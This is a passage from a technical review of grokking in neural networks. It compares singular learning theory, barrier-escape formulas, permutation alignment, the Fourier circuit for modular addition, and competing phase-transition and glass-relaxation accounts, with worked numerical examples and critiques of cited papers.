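Singular learning theory also predicts abrupt changes, which it calls phase transitions. They look like a natural explanation for sudden changes in training, but they concern a different process. Bayesian learning does not follow a path through weight space. It gives every weight setting a probability, based on how well the setting fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. A region's share of the probability depends on its free energy, which for a large number of examples n is approximately

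F = n·L + λ·log n

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is the region's LLC. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.01 and an LLC of 10, while region B has zero loss and an LLC of 20. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 79 for A and 138 for B, so A is strongly favoured despite its worse fit. With 100,000 examples, it is about 1,115 for A and 230 for B, so B is favoured. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples. If both regions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower LLC is favoured once there are enough examples.

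The switch happens as the number of examples, n, grows, not as training continues. In a run on a fixed data set, n is constant, so the formula cannot be used to predict when the run will move from one region to another, or whether it will move at all. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They use the theory to determine which of two solutions is preferred, and separately study when the optimizer moves between them by measuring the LLC during grokking.

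Some evidence suggests that the two processes are related. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a very small network whose possible solutions form regular polygons. The same polygons determined both the Bayesian transitions and the stages of SGD training. Researchers have since looked for similar links by tracking the LLC in transformers, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the connection to SGD as a conjecture.

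A proper argument about training time needs a model of how the optimizer moves. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, supply one for gradient descent with small, equal noise in every direction. They consider two separate sets of zero-loss weights with a single pass between them. If h is the height of the pass, d the number of weights and T the noise level, the average time to cross is given by

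log(time) ≈ h/T + (λ − d/2)·log T + (m − 1)·log log(1/T) + constant

Since log T is negative when T is small, the network stays longer in a region with a lower LLC. When T is 0.0001, an LLC lower by 1/4 makes the stay ten times as long, all else being equal. At low noise, the height of the pass matters much more than the LLC, because h/T grows far faster than the magnitude of log T as the noise decreases.

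The formula therefore relates the LLC only to the average time needed to cross a loss barrier. It does not give the chance of a crossing within a given number of steps, and it does not cover movement within a connected set of minima, such as the drift from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). Wang and Zhu leave open the extension to SGD, whose noise varies with position and direction.

### Treating equivalent networks as one

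Both barriers in the two-weight valley separate networks that compute the same function. Dividing w₁ by 4 and multiplying w₂ by 4 turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2), and reversing both signs turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1). If we treat networks related by such symmetries as one, the entire curve is a single solution. Researchers often do this for permutation symmetries, using the alignment described earlier.

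A network's hidden units can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. VGG-16 has about 10^35,160 possible orderings, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which introduces three methods for finding a good one. The fastest, weight matching, chooses an ordering for one layer at a time to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible. In the paper's experiments, there was no barrier after alignment between independently trained networks on MNIST or between very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%.

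They also tried the method at different points during training. In simple fully connected networks, they could not find connectivity early on, and it emerged gradually. This could mean that the runs start in truly different places and later converge on equivalent ones.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) gives a different explanation, which is that weight matching relies on large weights that develop late in training, so it missed a correspondence that was already there. In a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, weight matching failed before about epoch 80, but the ordering computed at the end of training worked at nearly every epoch when applied to earlier checkpoints. It gave a barrier in classification error of 3% to 8%, compared with around 70% between the finished networks without alignment. The low barrier is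 weaker evidence in the first few epochs, when both networks still make so many errors that mixing them cannot add many more.

The neuron ordering that aligned two runs also aligned their siblings, provided that the siblings had branched after about epoch 5, when branches no longer diverged. This supports the idea that siblings share a basin and that alignment maps one whole basin onto another. It does not show that all runs share one basin once their neurons are reordered. When Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to a third, the barrier between the first two remained much higher than when those two were aligned directly to each other, though it shrank in wider networks.

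Width is also the main limit on permutation alignment. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers after aligning ResNet-20s of ordinary or double width. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites evidence that very wide networks tend to connect even without alignment, because as width grows, the average of their weights behaves more like an ensemble, which combines the outputs of separate networks. Flat loss along the line between two very wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they found the same solution. A barrier that remains after alignment is also inconclusive, since a better alignment may exist.

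Transformers also have continuous symmetries. An attention head, the component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses, multiplies pairs of weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix M and the other by the inverse of M leaves their product unchanged, just as in the two-weight valley. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses gradient descent to find the transformations of two models that minimize the loss along the line between them. The loss is the average error in predicting the next token of Wikipedia text.

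| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

For Pythia-1B, weight matching alone left a barrier of 4.75, slightly higher than before alignment, so most of the barrier came from differences that weight matching had not resolved. The aligned mixtures performed worse than the original models. On science questions, the aligned Pythia-1B mixture answered 64% correctly, compared with 84% for the original and 36% for an unaligned mixture. But some mixtures predicted Wikipedia text better than either original model, which suggests that the search had partly fitted them to that text. The low barriers may therefore overstate how similar the models are in general.

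Li and Shen compared only finished models, but continuous symmetries also affect the before-and-after test. A single run is unlikely to swap its units partway through training, but noise or weight decay can move it gradually along a continuous symmetry. A move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) produces a barrier of 0.16 without changing what the network computes. A barrier across a transition is better evidence of a new solution if it remains after aligning the checkpoints to account for these symmetries.

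### Which definition a claim needs

Claims about late transitions use "basin" for different purposes, and each purpose needs its own definition and evidence.

| Claim about the transition | Definition needed | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run moved to a place where its weights no longer average well with the earlier ones | Linear basin | Loss barrier on the straight line |
| The run could not have got there without a rise in loss | Connected low-loss region | Search for a curved path below the threshold |
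| Noise delayed the move or makes it hard to reverse | Region confined by entropic barriers | Curvature along low-loss paths, and drift at the noise level used in training |
| The run moved to a more degenerate solution | Neighbourhood ranked by its LLC | LLC estimates before and after |

The claim that a run could not have avoided a rise in loss is the hardest to establish, because a single low-loss path would refute it and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A rise in the run's own training loss shows only that the path it took passed through higher loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) can support a claim about which solution is more degenerate, but a claim about when the run moves to that solution also needs a model of the optimizer.

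## What changes inside a network when it groks

Grokking occurs in networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size.

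The main example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" was division modulo 97. A network with two layers and about 400,000 weights trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps, but it showed almost no sign of generalizing until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach similar accuracy on the equations it had not seen. The loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

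The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When a network trained on 25–30% of the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose together.

Training continues to change the network after it gets every training example right. The loss in these experiments is usually cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Raising that probability always lowers the loss a little, so the gradient never quite vanishes.

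### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. Every step used the whole training set, so grokking does not require the noise from random batches.

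The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, it treats the number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. It then computes the answer in three steps:

1. The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The middle layers multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
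3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, equal to cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is the same as cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the angles for 3 and 6 are about 154° and 309°. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. Step 2 gives −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine, which are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. Step 3 gives the scores in the first row below.

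| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its lead is only 0.38. Adding the second widens the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer but mostly don't match elsewhere. The effect is greater with a larger modulus. In the network that added modulo 113, frequency 14 alone gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, while frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990.

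That network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of them from the logits, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Four more runs with different random seeds learned the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks adding modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy when trained with Adam, and 9.3 when trained with an alternative rule called DFC.

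The starting weights may largely determine which frequencies a network learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks in which each hidden unit ends up with a single frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of training, that frequencies compete within each unit and that the winner is the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned. This is a kind of early commitment, but it concerns single units, and most of their experiments trained on the complete table, so grokking could not occur.

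### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back through the saved checkpoints and measure how far the network had come. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits. It falls as the Fourier circuit, the part of the network that does the addition on the circle, becomes able to solve the task.
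- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are missing from the logits. It rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
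| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built its general method over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary loss curves hardly moved. Test loss fell only when the network lost what it had memorized, which had been adding wrong scores on unseen pairs. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

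Accuracy makes the change look more sudden than it is, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose leftover memorization gives a wrong answer a score of 6, while the Fourier circuit's score for the right answer climbs steadily from 0 to 10. The network's answer switches from wrong to right when the climbing score passes 6.

Restricted and excluded loss depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they can show in hindsight that progress was gradual but can't predict when a network will grok. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) found a similar pattern in a simpler architecture by measuring how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. This concentration grew slowly from early in training and then faster.

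Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, distinguished the features a network has learned from how it uses them. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. During this window, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, while training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%. At intervals they also fitted a new output layer to the hidden units, using only the training pairs, without putting it into the network. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the hidden units already held what the network needed to generalize.

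These networks were trained with updates whose length does not shrink with the gradient, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is flat. This may make such hidden progress easier to produce than under Adam.

### Why weight decay can favour generalization

If the network already fits its training data, something other than fit must favour the new circuit. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay does. They call a circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm (the length of the vector formed by the weights). Because cross-entropy rewards larger logits while weight decay penalizes larger weights, a network can lower its total objective by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one, even if all its training answers stay the same.

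Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a weight norm of 20 to reach a given confidence, and a generalizing circuit needs 10. If the penalty is proportional to the squared norm, it is four times as large for the memorizing circuit. The network still memorizes first if the memorizing circuit is quicker to learn. The generalizing circuit takes over later because it reaches the same confidence with a smaller penalty.

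A memorizing circuit has to store every training example, so the parameter norm it needs to produce a given logit should grow with the amount of data, while a generalizing circuit should need the same norm however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data to generalize. As expected, the required norm rose with the amount of data only in the memorizing networks.

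The theory implies that the two circuits are equally efficient at some critical amount of data, and that grokking should be reversible. To test this, the researchers trained a network on the full addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, and this threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. The network had no errors to fix, because the general solution still answered every remaining example correctly, yet it moved to another solution that also fitted the data.

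They also trained 200 networks with close to the critical amount of data, where neither circuit should dominate. At least six of them generalized late but only partly. In one run, test accuracy ended at 83%.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division run that took a million steps had none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suspect that gradient descent has a weaker preference of its own for efficient circuits. The evidence on whether weight decay is necessary is mixed:

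- Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some regularization, meaning any method that discourages overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Their main run lasted only 40,000 steps, so an unregularized network might have grokked later.
- *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms.
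- Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that a simple model can grok with no weight decay, and that too much prevents it from reaching high test accuracy. Their model has one weak but reliable input and many noisy ones. It quickly fits the training labels using the noise, then slowly learns to use the reliable input.

The last result shows that a weak signal alone can cause a long delay. Weight decay is one cause of grokking, and probably the main one in the modular addition networks that Nanda and Varma studied, but similar learning curves can have other causes.

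### Slow movement after a fast fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe how weight decay moves a network that already fits its data. They study gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise. If F is the training loss and λ the strength of weight decay, the weights w change at the rate

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

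When λ is very small, the first term dominates at the start, so the network follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay until it reaches a set of critical points, where the gradient of F is zero. Only the second term then has any lasting effect. After a time of about 1/λ, the network starts to move along this set in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest without leaving it.

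*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model with only three weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its single training example has three inputs of 1 and the correct output 3, so the loss is zero on the plane where the weights add up to 3. Suppose training first reaches (3, 1, −1). These weights fit the training example, but given the inputs 2, 5 and 1 the model returns 10 instead of their sum, 8. Weight decay then moves the weights across the plane to approximately (1, 1, 1), the point with the smallest norm, where the model adds any three numbers correctly. The loss is zero all along the straight line between the two points, so this model groks without leaving its linear basin.

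On a curved set of solutions, such as the two-weight valley, the same kind of slide can leave a barrier between its ends.

Boursier and colleagues also tested the theory on a larger problem, filling in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. Three patterns of rows and columns were enough to generate the whole table. Training loss was near zero by time 1, but the solution used many more than three patterns. Test loss began to fall around time 100, and by about time 10,000 only the three true patterns remained.

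The theory does not apply directly to the modular addition networks. It assumes that without weight decay the weights would settle at a finite point, but under cross-entropy they grow without limit once the network classifies everything correctly. The researchers also define their set of critical points as connected and assume it is smooth, so their proof is not evidence that a real network stays in one connected region. A smaller norm does not guarantee a lower test loss either.

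### Two algorithms in one basin

The network built its general method, the Fourier circuit, gradually, while it still relied on memorized answers. This is hard to reconcile with a common account of grokking, in which the network moves around the bottom of a memorizing basin until it reaches a generalizing one by chance.

Alternatively, what looks like one basin may hold both algorithms. In a space with so many dimensions, a single training step can improve memorization in some directions and the general circuit in others. The shape of the loss around the network would then mostly reflect whichever algorithm currently has more influence on the output, and the other could grow while barely changing that shape.

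In the modular addition run, the general circuit starts to form before test accuracy jumps, but only after the network has memorized its data. Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused during the first 1,400 epochs, so the run doesn't quite support a strong version of this argument, in which the general circuit grows from the first steps.

The choice of frequencies is a good reason to doubt that all solutions to the task share a basin. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and a network that uses 14 and 35 has very different weights from one that uses 2 and 9. Reordering hidden units does not turn one into the other, although distance alone does not establish a barrier between them. The choice of frequencies matters less for a single run, where the question is whether the network before grokking shares a basin with the network after it.

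Another objection is that adding a circuit already counts as changing basin, because two networks are in the same basin only if they compute their answers through the same intermediate steps. A network that gains one circuit and loses another then passes through many basins, however smooth the change. But by that definition, the strong form of early commitment fails for almost any network that keeps learning new features, including image classifiers with no late transition. The definition is useful for comparing algorithms, but it does not establish whether a region of higher loss separates them.

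Kumar and Sankaranarayanan checked the training loss at every step of their window and found it flat, so their networks followed a low-loss route from failing on unseen pairs to mostly succeeding. The two ends of that route are therefore in the same connected low-loss region, if the threshold for low loss is set just above the loss in the window. They may still be in different linear basins, because the route may bend and the straight line between its ends may cross higher loss. The gradual growth of a circuit doesn't show whether they are, since restricted and excluded loss describe only the networks that the run passed through, not interpolations between them.

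## Whether grokking crosses a barrier

A network can build its general method gradually and still have to pass through higher loss before that method takes over. Researchers have proposed four relevant explanations of grokking: a move to a more degenerate solution, an escape over a loss barrier, a slow relaxation with no barrier, and a mismatch between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the test data.

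### A move to a more degenerate solution

Cullen and colleagues treat grokking as a move from a memorizing basin with a higher LLC to a generalizing basin with a lower one. Their network adds two numbers modulo p. It has one layer of K hidden units that square their inputs, and it is simple enough that they can derive formulas for the LLC.

The LLC of the generalizing solution can be calculated by counting the directions in weight space that change the network's output. Each of the K hidden units has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so 3p − 1 directions per unit remain. Each contributes ½, as at an ordinary quadratic minimum, which gives an LLC of ½K(3p − 1). The LLC of the memorizing solution is between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, assuming that the hidden layer stays as it was at the start and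 only the outgoing weights learn.

Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. With these values, the formulas give an LLC of about 80,900 for the generalizing solution and between 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing one, the reverse of the order they propose. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula leaves out the hidden layer's weights. The generalizing formula also assumes that no hidden units are redundant, and Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may have a lower LLC than it predicts. In their experiments, the final LLC did grow in proportion to p and K, as the formula predicts, but the formulas do not establish that memorizing solutions have the higher LLC.

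In 100 runs with different seeds, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak before the networks generalized, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The estimate uses only training data, so it is not just a restatement of the test loss. Total curvature also rose and then fell until the networks had generalized, but then rose again while the LLC kept falling.

A falling LLC does not show that a run crossed a barrier. For example, suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and the loss x²y⁴. At (0, 1) the loss behaves like x², so the LLC is ½. At (0, 0) the LLC is ¼. The loss is zero all along the straight line between these points, so the network can halve its LLC without leaving its linear basin. The LLC and curvature curves describe individual checkpoints, not the loss between them. Cullen and colleagues describe the run as moving "within the low-loss landscape", which could mean moving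 along one valley or jumping between two.

It is also unclear how much a preference for such regions drives the change. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tested a related idea with sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training toward flatter regions. This method sped up generalization in settings where grokking already occurred, whereas adding weight decay could trigger grokking. Flatness and a low LLC are different properties, but the result suggests that a bias toward flat regions may affect the speed of grokking more than whether it happens.

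*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), from which Cullen and colleagues take their stages of training, argues that the training data determine whether the hidden units can settle into memorizing solutions, generalizing solutions or both. In one experiment, networks learned addition modulo 127 from 20% of the addition table. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 they found general solutions, and with 0.005 they found solutions that did not generalize. So with little data, the learning rate can affect which kind of solution a network reaches. Because the learning rates differed from the start, the experiment cannot show when during training the outcome becomes fixed.

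### Noise that carries the network over a barrier

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner describe a case where the barrier is explicit. They trained a linear network with three layers and 170 weights. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The task contains two patterns that link inputs to outputs, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The network's rank is the number of patterns it has learned.

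A penalty on large weights can trap this network. Let s be the strength with which it has learned the weaker pattern, and β the strength of the penalty. If the three layers share the work equally, each contributes a factor of s^(1/3), and the quantity that training lowers is

½(s − 0.8)² + (3β/2)·s^(2/3)

When s is near zero, increasing it raises the penalty faster than it lowers the error. With β at 0.32, raising s from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.0048 to the penalty and lowers the error by only 0.0008. For a network that has not learned the pattern at all, the total of error and penalty therefore has to rise before learning the pattern can reduce it.

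Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in this trap deliberately. They strengthened the penalty until the network lost the weaker pattern, then reduced it to 0.32 and continued training with SGD. The network stayed at rank 1 for about 5,500 epochs before it abruptly reached rank 2. Starting from random weights, the network reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs. A network that had lost both patterns recovered them one at a time, over more than 10,000 epochs in total.

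Their explanation uses the main term of Wang and Zhu's escape formula. With a barrier of height ΔE and noise level T, the average escape time τ is given by

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

For SGD, T is proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size, so ln τ should increase linearly with B/η. The waiting time τ is therefore very sensitive to η and B. If ΔE/T is 5, halving the learning rate doubles the ratio to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times as long.

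Escape times measured at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, fit a straight line well (R² = 0.991). This is good evidence for a barrier, but it is less decisive than it looks, because a process with no barrier that slows down in proportion to the learning rate would fit the same line with an R² of about 0.91 at these five values. Every run used a batch size of 64, so the experiment did not test how escape time depends on batch size, which is also part of the law.

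A bigger problem is that the slope of the line implies a barrier height of 0.15, while the paper gives 0.003 for the lowest path out of the trap. The paper attributes the difference to the other 169 directions in weight space, which affect how easily a network moving at random finds that path. But in the standard formula, those directions contribute a term that doesn't depend on the noise level, so it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope and can't explain a fiftyfold difference. An error in the estimated noise level could explain it, because it would scale the implied barrier by the same factor.

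The figure of 0.003 does not follow from the paper's equations either. With β at 0.32, they give these values:

| Position | Strength s | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped state | 0 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Top of the barrier | 0.093 | 0.250 | 0.098 | 0.348 |
| Pattern learned | 0.343 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.340 |

The barrier is 0.028, still about five times lower than the slope implies. The total is also higher in the rank-2 state, which the network reaches when it learns the pattern, than in the trapped state, although the paper describes the rank-2 state as the best available. By these equations, rank 2 is better only when β is below about 0.295. Either the equations describe the trained network poorly, or the network moved from the trapped state to one with a higher total.

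The error column matters more for early commitment, because the error falls along the whole path from the trapped state to the learned one. The penalty alone therefore creates the barrier, and someone who measured only training loss would see no rise. When a run uses a strong weight penalty, the test for a barrier has to specify whether the loss includes the penalty.

The experiment shows that noise can free a trapped network after a long delay. It is weaker evidence that grokking works this way, for three reasons.

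- An untrapped network learned both patterns almost at once, so ordinary training did not lead into the trap. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that on tasks with many patterns, a network could learn some and stall on others, but they did not demonstrate this.
- The trapped network had not memorized anything. They made the learning curves look more like grokking by training on only 25 examples, which left a gap between training and test error for about 1,500 epochs. But a linear network cannot fit noisy data exactly, so training error was still well above zero during the delay and fell at the same time as test error. They conclude that grokking does not need memorization. A simpler reading is that this is a different kind of delay.
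- Networks can grok without batch noise, as the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues did.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also describes grokking as an escape from a temporary trap. Its evidence is that training follows a low-dimensional path while the curvature around that path grows. The curvature grew for about 30,000 steps before generalization at a learning rate of 0.0001, and for about 1,000 at 0.01. A hundredfold increase in the learning rate thus shortened this period only about thirtyfold, far less than an exponential law would predict for a barrier high enough to cause a long delay. High curvature around a path also doesn't mean that the loss rises along it.

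### A phase transition or a slow relaxation

Two other groups use ideas from the physics of materials and reach opposite conclusions. In a first-order phase transition, such as water turning to vapour, a free-energy barrier separates two distinct states. Free energy combines the energy of a state with its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements produce it. A glass, by contrast, forms when a liquid cools so quickly that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, which then slowly shifts toward a more stable one.

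Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argued for a first-order transition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They studied networks at equilibrium, trained with added noise until the statistics of the weights stopped changing. Their theory predicts that as the noise falls or the amount of data grows, a second preferred setting appears for the weights of each hidden unit. This setting encodes a useful feature, whereas the first does not reflect the structure of the task. The theory also predicts an intermediate mixed phase, in which some units have switched to the second setting and others have not, like droplets forming in vapour. In experiments with 200 networks, the distribution of weights matched the prediction more closely as the networks grew.

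Like the free-energy argument from singular learning theory, this theory concerns which state is most probable, not how long a run on fixed data takes to reach it. The main calculation also removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the same features appear with finite data sets, where a gap exists.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier directly. They trained a one-layer transformer on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, using half of the 4,489 pairs. They estimated the volume of weight settings that produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy.

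The researchers estimated how much volume of weight space each combination of loss and accuracy has. They simulated the weights as moving particles and pushed the network away from combinations it had already visited, so that it visited rare combinations as often as common ones. They then used the accumulated push to estimate each combination's volume. This took 60 million updates for x + y and 80 million for x² + y, the two tasks on which networks grokked.

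Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier, which would appear as a range of test accuracies that very few weight settings produce at low training loss. Generalizing networks took up far more volume in weight space than memorizing ones with the same training loss, and the typical test accuracy changed smoothly with the loss. Ordinary training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, reached low loss in the smaller memorizing region and only later moved to the larger generalizing one. Zhang and colleagues compare the fast fit to rapid cooling and the later change to the slow relaxation of a glass.

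Two further experiments support the view that the optimizer causes the delay. In one, networks barely grokked when their weight norm was held at 30, and test accuracy stayed close to the typical value throughout training. The other used WanD, an optimizer that pushes the network away from training losses it has already visited. It reached high test accuracy in about 2,000 steps, much like AdamW, but with almost no memorizing phase. The weight norm grew to about 175, so a network can reach a general solution without shrinking its weights.

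The weakest step is concluding from the absence of an entropy barrier on the map that there is no barrier between particular networks. The map has only two coordinates, so it groups together networks that may be far apart in weight space. Suppose memorizing networks filled one valley of the loss landscape and generalizing networks another, with a high ridge between them. If both valleys had side pockets of networks with middling accuracy, every level of accuracy would have plenty of volume, and the map would show no gap despite the ridge.

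The map also differs from the conditions of training in two ways. Zhang and colleagues confined the weights to fixed ranges to keep the volume finite, and the volumes depend on those ranges. They also left out weight decay, which AdamW applied in the runs they compared with the map. If the map included it, networks with large norms would count for less. A penalty can also create a barrier where the training loss has none, as it does in the linear network.

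The results of Zhang and colleagues conflict with the first-order theory less than their claim to have overturned it suggests. Rubin and colleagues predict a jump in the weights of individual hidden units, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole networks. In the mixed phase, units switch a few at a time, so accuracy can improve smoothly even if each unit changes abruptly. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the error falls by about 30% across this phase. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement.

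In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a standard test from physics for a true phase transition, which gets sharper without limit as the system grows, while the sharpness of a smooth change levels off. They varied the modulus up to 397 and measured how strongly a few directions dominate the network's internal representations at the end of training. The change occurred when about 40% of the table was used for training. It became sharper with larger moduli, and the variation between seeds kept growing, which favours a true transition over a simple model of a smooth one. One statistic pointed to a first-order transition at the largest sizes, but the seeds did not split into two distinct groups, so the type of transition is still unresolved. Like the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the test concerns the amount of data, not a barrier that a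 single run crosses.

If there is no barrier, something else must explain the delay. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the network wanders at random through a set of zero-loss weights with narrow ravines and wide valleys, and eventually finds a wide valley. If a direct route takes n steps, a random walk takes about n² steps to cover the same distance. So if memorization took 1,000 steps, grokking would take about a million, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. But the calculation assumes that both phases cover the same distance, and one matching pair of numbers is weak evidence.

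In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how networks' weights move during training. The distance the weights travelled in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs, and another hundredfold by the end of training at epoch 10,000. After the networks had memorized their data, their path was almost straight within each 20-epoch window, and became more winding only once they had generalized. This looks more like a slow, steady drift than a random search. However, the runs used the whole training set at every step, and the only noise was a tiny amount the researchers added as a probe, so the weights had little chance to wander randomly.

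Chan and colleagues also randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within a layer whenever the path became too straight, and the networks generalized much sooner. Large random noise had a similar effect. The researchers take this as support for the glass theory, but a large enough change to the weights would also help a network cross a barrier, so the results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

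### Weights that fit only half the table

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) compares two regions of weight settings, each of them connected. One contains all settings with low loss on the training data, and the other contains all settings with low loss on the test data. A memorizing network is in the first region but not the second, and a generalizing network is in both. In this account, a network can grok only if the regions are misaligned, meaning that a large part of the training region lies outside the test region. How long the network takes to reach the overlap depends on the optimizer and its settings.

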